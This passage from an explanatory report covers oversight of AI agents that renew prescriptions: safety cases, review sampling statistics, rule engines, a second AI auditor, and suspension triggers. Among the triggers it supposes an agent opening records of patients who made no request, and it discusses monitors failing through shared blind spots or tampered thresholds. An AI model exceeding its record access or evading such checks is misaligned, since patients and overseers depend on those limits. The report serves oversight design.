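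The entry also lets the agent's authority vary between patients. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans, Porter and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI system act alone on cases that meet set criteria and support a clinician on the rest. At A3, the agent would renew straightforward requests itself but send Ruth's to a doctor if she mentioned feeling faint. This approach fails if the agent misjudges which requests are straightforward. Ruth's will look straightforward if nobody recorded her allergy and she doesn't mention it.

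Clinics may also disagree about whether A3 is acceptable for renewals. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* reserves treatment selection for physicians but lets software carry out some routine steps, such as scheduling follow-up. Its examples don't include renewals. Utah's medical board regards a renewal as a clinical decision, so it would presumably group renewals with treatment selection.

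The owner should be one person, because a committee that meets monthly can't stop an agent between meetings. Kallur reports that the American Medical Association would assign accountability according to each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By that standard, a medical director who can't switch the agent off or never sees its error reports is not really its owner.

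### The case for letting it act

The scope entry sets out what the agent may do. The safety case that Liu and Liu propose explains why the clinic believes this is safe and states the remaining risks. Safety cases are older than clinical agents. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a 2020 article on accountability and safety, notes that writing one exposes assumptions that might otherwise go unstated and lets others challenge them.

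Liu and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, divide such a case into four areas. The clinic could fill them in like this:

| Area | What the clinic claims | How it could test the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation and control | The agent can send only the orders in its scope entry | Try to make it change a dose or renew despite an allergy, and check that the server refuses |
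| Records and obligations | Staff can reconstruct any renewal and see what is still due | Ask someone who wasn't involved to reconstruct 20 renewals from the log |
| Supervision and rescue | A doctor can take over in time | Switch the agent off without warning and measure how long it takes for a doctor to accept every open request |
| Continuing evidence | The agent stays safe as the software, staff and patients change | Rerun a fixed set of difficult cases after every update |

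Developers would supply evidence about each version of the model, but the health system would be responsible for the safety case, because supervision and rescue depend on local arrangements. The people who write a safety case usually want to use the system, so the clinic should ask someone with no stake in the project to look for flaws in the case.

The second area covers a problem that reviews of individual decisions can miss. Liu and Liu describe an invented patient on warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular blood tests, who is travelling when a test is due. The agent reschedules the test, continues the usual dose, correctly reports that his last result was fine, and closes the task. Each step is defensible if the clinic's protocol allows it, but closing the task may delete the only reminder of the new test.

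Liu and Liu propose a ledger that gives each obligation a deadline and an owner. An obligation stays open until someone has reviewed the result or a clinician has cancelled the test and recorded why. If Ruth's agent renews her tablets and asks for a repeat potassium test, the test should stay open on the ledger after the renewal is complete. Liu and Liu have not tested the framework, and they expect it to add little for limited tasks that end in a clinician's review. The ledger still seems worthwhile for renewals that depend on a later test.

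### What to ask before buying

On 17 September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI, two American organisations, issued joint advice for hospitals called *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* (Duane Morris, *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance on Provider Use*, 2025). *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a commentary on the advice, describes the Joint Commission as the main accreditor of American hospitals and the coalition as a clinician-led group that includes industry.

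The two organisations advise hospitals to ask how the vendor tested the tool, which biases and limitations it knows about, and whether it will check or adjust the tool on a sample of local patients. AHRQ adds questions about how often the tool fabricates information, how the vendor discloses model updates, and how well the tool fits existing workflows. Ruth's clinic should make these questions specific. For example, it should ask "How often does it use an old potassium result when a newer one exists?" because that error could harm her, and a general accuracy figure averaged over easy cases may not reveal it.

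The contract should require the vendor to give notice before changing the model, and should specify who monitors performance. The clinic should also read the liability terms. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that Doctronic's terms of service capped claims at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. It proposed that the cap not apply to prescription renewals in the pilot, and that the company delete the statement that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice."

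The next step is to run the agent in shadow mode for perhaps two months and compare its decisions with the doctors'. The doctors' decisions are an imperfect standard, since busy clinicians approve some renewals with little review. A separate doctor should therefore judge the cases where the agent and the doctors disagreed, without knowing which decision was the agent's. She should also judge a sample of cases where they agreed, to find errors that both made.

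Larger organisations may eventually do some of this work for others. TechTarget's *ARPA-H selects 6 teams for agentic cardiovascular AI program* reports that Duke University will set up tests of heart-care agents at five health systems and at rural sites, using Epic and Oracle records. Kaiser Permanente plans shadow-mode deployments and randomised trials, and will publish reusable deployment plans. A small clinic could start from these, but would still have to check that the agent finds results in its own records.

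### How many reviewed renewals are enough?

In the next stage, the agent drafts renewals and a doctor reviews each one before it goes out. Suppose the doctor reviews 250 and finds no errors that could plausibly put a patient in hospital. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for trials, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 1.2% (0.988^250 ≈ 0.05). At that rate, the next 1,000 renewals would include about 12 of them.

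To show that the rate is below 0.5%, the clinic needs about 600 reviewed renewals with no serious error. If the doctor finds one, it needs about 950 in total, and if she finds two, about 1,260. The clinic should choose the threshold before it starts, because if it checks the figures every week and stops as soon as they look favourable, it will tend to stop during a lucky run. The calculation assumes that the doctor notices every serious error. If she catches only three in four, finding none in 600 renewals shows only that the true rate is below about 0.67%.

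Collecting that many cases can take a long time. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites data published by KUER, a Utah radio station, on Doctronic's first nine months of 2026. Patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, an average of fewer than 67 for each of nine drug groups. Even if 67 cases included no serious errors, the true rate of such errors could still be more than 4%. The data are hard to reconcile with the state's earlier report that the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, though the two counts may treat abandoned or ineligible requests differently.

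At A3, doctors would review renewals after they go out, and eventually only a sample of them. Suppose the agent sends 1,000 renewals a month, each with a 0.5% chance of being seriously wrong, and a doctor checks a random 10%. The chance that she sees no serious error is

0.995^100 ≈ 0.61

In most months, then, the reviewer would report no serious errors, although on average five patients would have received a seriously wrong renewal. This assumes that she recognises every error she sees. If she recognised only half, she would have about a 78% chance of reporting none in a given month. Over six months, she would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error if she recognised every error she saw, but by then about 30 patients would have received a seriously wrong renewal.

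The main problem with reducing review over time is that review before a renewal can stop a bad one, while a later sample mainly estimates how common bad renewals are. The sample doesn't protect the 900 renewals outside it unless the doctor finds a problem and the clinic then looks for similar cases. A clinic that moves to 10% review because the first 250 cases went well also gives up its best source of evidence while the error rate could plausibly still be high.

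Sampling by risk makes better use of the doctor's time. Suppose five of the 1,000 renewals are seriously wrong. The clinic flags 200 as riskier, perhaps because the patient has a new medicine or kidney disease. The doctor still reviews 100, but takes 80 from the flagged group and 20 from the rest.

| Where the five errors are | Chance of seeing none, random sample | Chance of seeing none, sample by risk |
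|---|---|---|
| Four in the flagged group, one outside | 59% | 12% |
| All five outside the flagged group | 59% | 88% |

Reviewing the cases a clinic considers riskiest finds problems far more often for the same amount of work, provided the clinic is right about where the risk lies. If it is wrong, it may overlook problems for longer, so it also needs to review a reasonable number of randomly chosen cases. It should report the two groups separately, because a combined error rate would exaggerate how often the agent is wrong overall.

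For the most dangerous requests, the clinic can avoid the problem by permanently requiring a doctor's review before the agent acts. The agent might renew lisinopril without review for patients with recent normal results, while a doctor approves every renewal of a blood thinner.

### Fixed rules that make the decision

Technical safeguards could stop some errors that a sample would miss. One option is to keep the LLM from making clinical decisions. Atman Health, one of the companies developing agents for ADVOCATE, the US heart-care programme, uses this design. According to the company (Hodson, 2026), an LLM reads records and talks to patients by phone and chat, while a separate engine makes the decisions from fixed rules. The engine has more than 9,000 clinical criteria and 6,900 schedules for adjusting doses. It checks for reasons to withhold a drug before proposing it, and records the logic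 and evidence behind each recommendation.

A rule-based engine gives the same answer whenever it receives the same facts, whereas the best agent in PhysicianBench often succeeded on one attempt at a task and failed on another. Doctors can also inspect and correct the engine's rules. Rahul Patel, Atman's chief executive, argues that an LLM cannot be allowed to act alone on reasoning that nobody can examine. Atman has yet to show that its design works, and plans a shadow-mode study at one centre before applying to the FDA.

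Correct rules can still produce a wrong decision if the LLM gives the engine false information. Suppose Ruth tells the LLM that she goes "a bit wobbly" when she gets out of bed. If the LLM records this as "no dizziness", the engine will apply its rules correctly and renew the tablets, and its log will show no error. The clinic can reduce this risk by sending structured data, such as her potassium result and its date, straight to the engine, and by asking her to answer the main safety questions with "yes" or "no".

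Rules can also be wrong, outdated or missing. One bad threshold would affect every patient it applied to, and a set of 9,000 criteria needs constant maintenance as guidelines change. A rule engine should pass any case its rules don't cover to a doctor, but it may not detect such a case. For example, a patient may meet every written condition and still have an unusual illness that makes the drug dangerous.

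### A second AI that checks the first

An organisation can also have a second system audit the agent's decisions. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* describes plans for an "overseer" that would monitor agents after deployment. Stanford is developing it, and TechTarget reports that it will have three stages: a filter for unusual cases, a check against rules, and an AI agent that investigates a recommendation in depth and explains its verdict.

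Suppose Ruth's renewal agent uses her old potassium result of 4.4 and misses last month's 5.8. The first stage might not flag the request, since it resembles thousands of other renewals. The second stage would also pass the request if it checked the number the agent supplied. The third stage could catch the error, but only if it searched Ruth's record itself and its search didn't have the same fault.

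This independence affects how many errors get through. Suppose the agent makes 10 serious errors in 1,000 renewals and the auditor catches 80% of the errors it has the information to detect. If it can detect all 10, it misses two. If five of them come from a gap in the record that both systems share, the auditor misses those five and one of the others, so six get through, three times as many.

The auditor also raises false alarms. If it wrongly questions 5% of the 990 sound renewals, it produces about 50 false alarms along with eight true ones. Only about one alarm in seven would be justified, so the doctor could develop alert fatigue.

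Using a different company's model for the auditor may help, but it doesn't guarantee independence. Two models may have learned the same outdated advice, and both will miss a symptom that nobody recorded. Liu and Liu warn that putting the supervisor outside the agent doesn't remove shared failures. They recommend testing what happens when the agent, the supervisor, the messaging system or their common infrastructure fails. The supervisor should also send regular signals that it is running, because otherwise a broken supervisor looks the same as a month without problems. The agent must not be able to change the supervisor's thresholds or its own permissions.

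For renewals, the rule check should probably come first, because it takes little compute and reliably catches clear violations. An auditing agent is more useful for what rules can't easily cover, such as a nurse's note about faintness. A doctor still needs to read a random sample, which can reveal errors that both systems make.

### Monitoring and incident reports

The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI advise hospitals to match monitoring to risk, based on how close a tool is to decisions about patients and what could happen if it performs badly. Hospitals should check a tool that drives clinical decisions more often than one that helps with paperwork. The two organisations also advise hospitals to use their existing quality and safety teams where possible, and to keep governing boards informed about AI use and its results. AHRQ advises comparing a tool's real performance with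 the vendor's figures.

Incident reports also need to record any part AI played. If Ruth is admitted with a dangerous heart rhythm, an ordinary form might record only "medication error, prescribing", and nobody searching the forms later would learn that an agent had read an old result. AHRQ recommends adding AI categories and training risk managers to recognise how AI may contribute to harm or obscure its cause. A useful report would include the software version, the data the agent read, what the doctor saw and whether anyone had approved the order. Staff should also report near misses, such as a wrong draft that a doctor corrected.

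The two organisations also want hospitals to report AI incidents confidentially to an independent body, which could share lessons without naming the hospital or patient. If ten clinics each saw one odd renewal, the body could find a pattern that no single clinic would notice. The organisations favour voluntary reports, partly to avoid a regulatory burden that might hold back innovation. Voluntary reports can reveal a fault but not how common it is, because they tend to be incomplete and a hospital that files many may just have more careful staff.

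### When to stop the agent

Suspension works best if the clinic agrees in advance what will trigger it, since people who have spent a year introducing an agent may be slow to stop it. Liu and Liu describe four states: delegated execution, restricted execution, recommendations only, and human control. These let the clinic reduce an agent's authority without always having to switch it off.

| Trigger | First response |
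|---|---|
| A serious error in a renewal that no doctor had approved | Return that drug to prior review the same day |
| The vendor changes the model without notice | Return every drug to prior review and rerun the test cases |
| Allergy or laboratory searches start to fail | Stop all renewals by the agent |
| The agent opens charts of patients who made no request | Cut off its access to records |
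| Doctors fall behind with their reviews | Reduce the number of requests the agent handles |

The last trigger is easy to neglect. Liu and Liu recommend that a clinic with too few reviewers narrow the agent's authority or add supervision rather than raise the threshold for review. They also argue that a hospital shouldn't wait for proof that the agent caused a problem before suspending it. A brief, unnecessary suspension wastes some time, but a delay could harm more patients.

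Any doctor or nurse on duty should be able to trigger a suspension, but only the owner should be able to end it. Liu and Liu would require a new decision by a person, with a stated scope and duration. An indicator returning to normal is not enough, because the cause may remain.

### Who does the work in the meantime?

When a clinic suspends an agent, its doctors have to handle the requests of patients who still need their medicines. If the clinic receives 1,000 requests a month and each takes a doctor three minutes, that is 50 hours a month, or about two and a half hours every working day. A clinic that gave this time to other duties when it adopted the agent needs a plan for getting it back. Pharmacists could cover some of the gap with emergency refills, which in Utah last 30 days or match the quantity last dispensed. But if the clinic suspended the agent because it had missed allergies,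 those refills could again supply drugs that patients are allergic to.

Staff must also still know how to do the task. AHRQ points to aviation, where autopilots turned pilots into supervisors, who at first missed warnings, trusted the system too much and lost manual skills. The clinic could have each doctor handle some renewals entirely by hand every week. It should also practise taking over at short notice. Liu and Liu distinguish a doctor who has followed the case from one who is new to it, and recommend testing both. They count a takeover as complete only when the doctor understands what has happened and accepts responsibility for what still needs to be done, so clicking "OK" on an alert is not enough.

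### Finding the patients affected

Stopping the agent protects future patients but not those whose renewals have already gone out. Suppose the laboratory changes its code for potassium on 1 March, and the agent keeps reading results under the old code until someone notices on 20 April. It sends 1,600 renewals in that time.

If the log records which potassium result each renewal relied on, a search can list the patients who had a newer one. Perhaps there are 210 of them, 7 with potassium above the limit. A doctor should call those 7 the same day, and the clinic should ask pharmacies to hold any tablets these patients haven't collected. Doctors can then review the other 203. If the log doesn't include the result, staff may have to open all 1,600 records, which would take 80 hours at three minutes each.

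The monthly sample wouldn't be enough for this, because it covers only a tenth of the patients. The clinic should also check the requests the agent passed to a doctor during those weeks, in case the doctor relied on an old result in the agent's summary. Patients should learn what happened even if they came to no harm, since some may have had symptoms they didn't connect with their tablets.

### Does it reduce harm, and who can afford it?

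There is little direct evidence that this kind of governance reduces harm to patients. The Joint Commission and the coalition based their advice on meetings, a survey of hospitals, existing frameworks and academic research. They haven't shown that fewer patients are injured in hospitals that follow it. Liu and Liu call for independent studies of whether their own proposals are feasible, how much work they create and how they affect care.

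There is better indirect evidence that checks can find real faults. An audit of the risk score that used cost as a stand-in for illness found a large racial bias, which the score's developer could then reduce. In Utah, criticism from the medical and pharmacy boards led officials to recommend removing flecainide from Doctronic's list. But nobody has measured how much harm these checks prevented or whether a simpler process would have found the same faults.

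Overseeing AI is hardest for small hospitals. The Joint Commission and the coalition suggest that an oversight group could include experts in clinical care, IT, security, compliance and safety, but they allow hospitals to use existing teams and get monitoring from vendors. This lowers the cost, but a vendor that monitors its own product has a reason to interpret doubtful results favourably. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* notes that the advice leaves many details to each organisation, and that it's unclear who should validate AI models in the US.

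Some of the cost doesn't depend on a clinic's size. A clinic with 100 renewals a month needs much the same contract, test cases, log and suspension plan as one with 1,000, but spreads the expense over a tenth as many renewals. Prior review of 600 cases would take it six months. If it then sampled 10%, a doctor would read ten renewals a month. At a serious error rate of 0.5%, she would see no serious errors in about 95% of months, and she would need five years to review another 600 cases.

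Reviewing all 100 renewals at two minutes each takes less than three and a half hours a month. A clinic of that size would usually do better to stay at A2, because moving to A3 would save the doctor very little time and remove most of the clinic's chance of noticing a problem. The choice is harder for a rural clinic that has no doctor available even for those hours, because, as Liu and Liu point out, restricting an agent can also do harm where the alternative is no timely care. Such a clinic might share reviewers with a larger hospital, but Ruth would still need a way to reach one without going through the agent.
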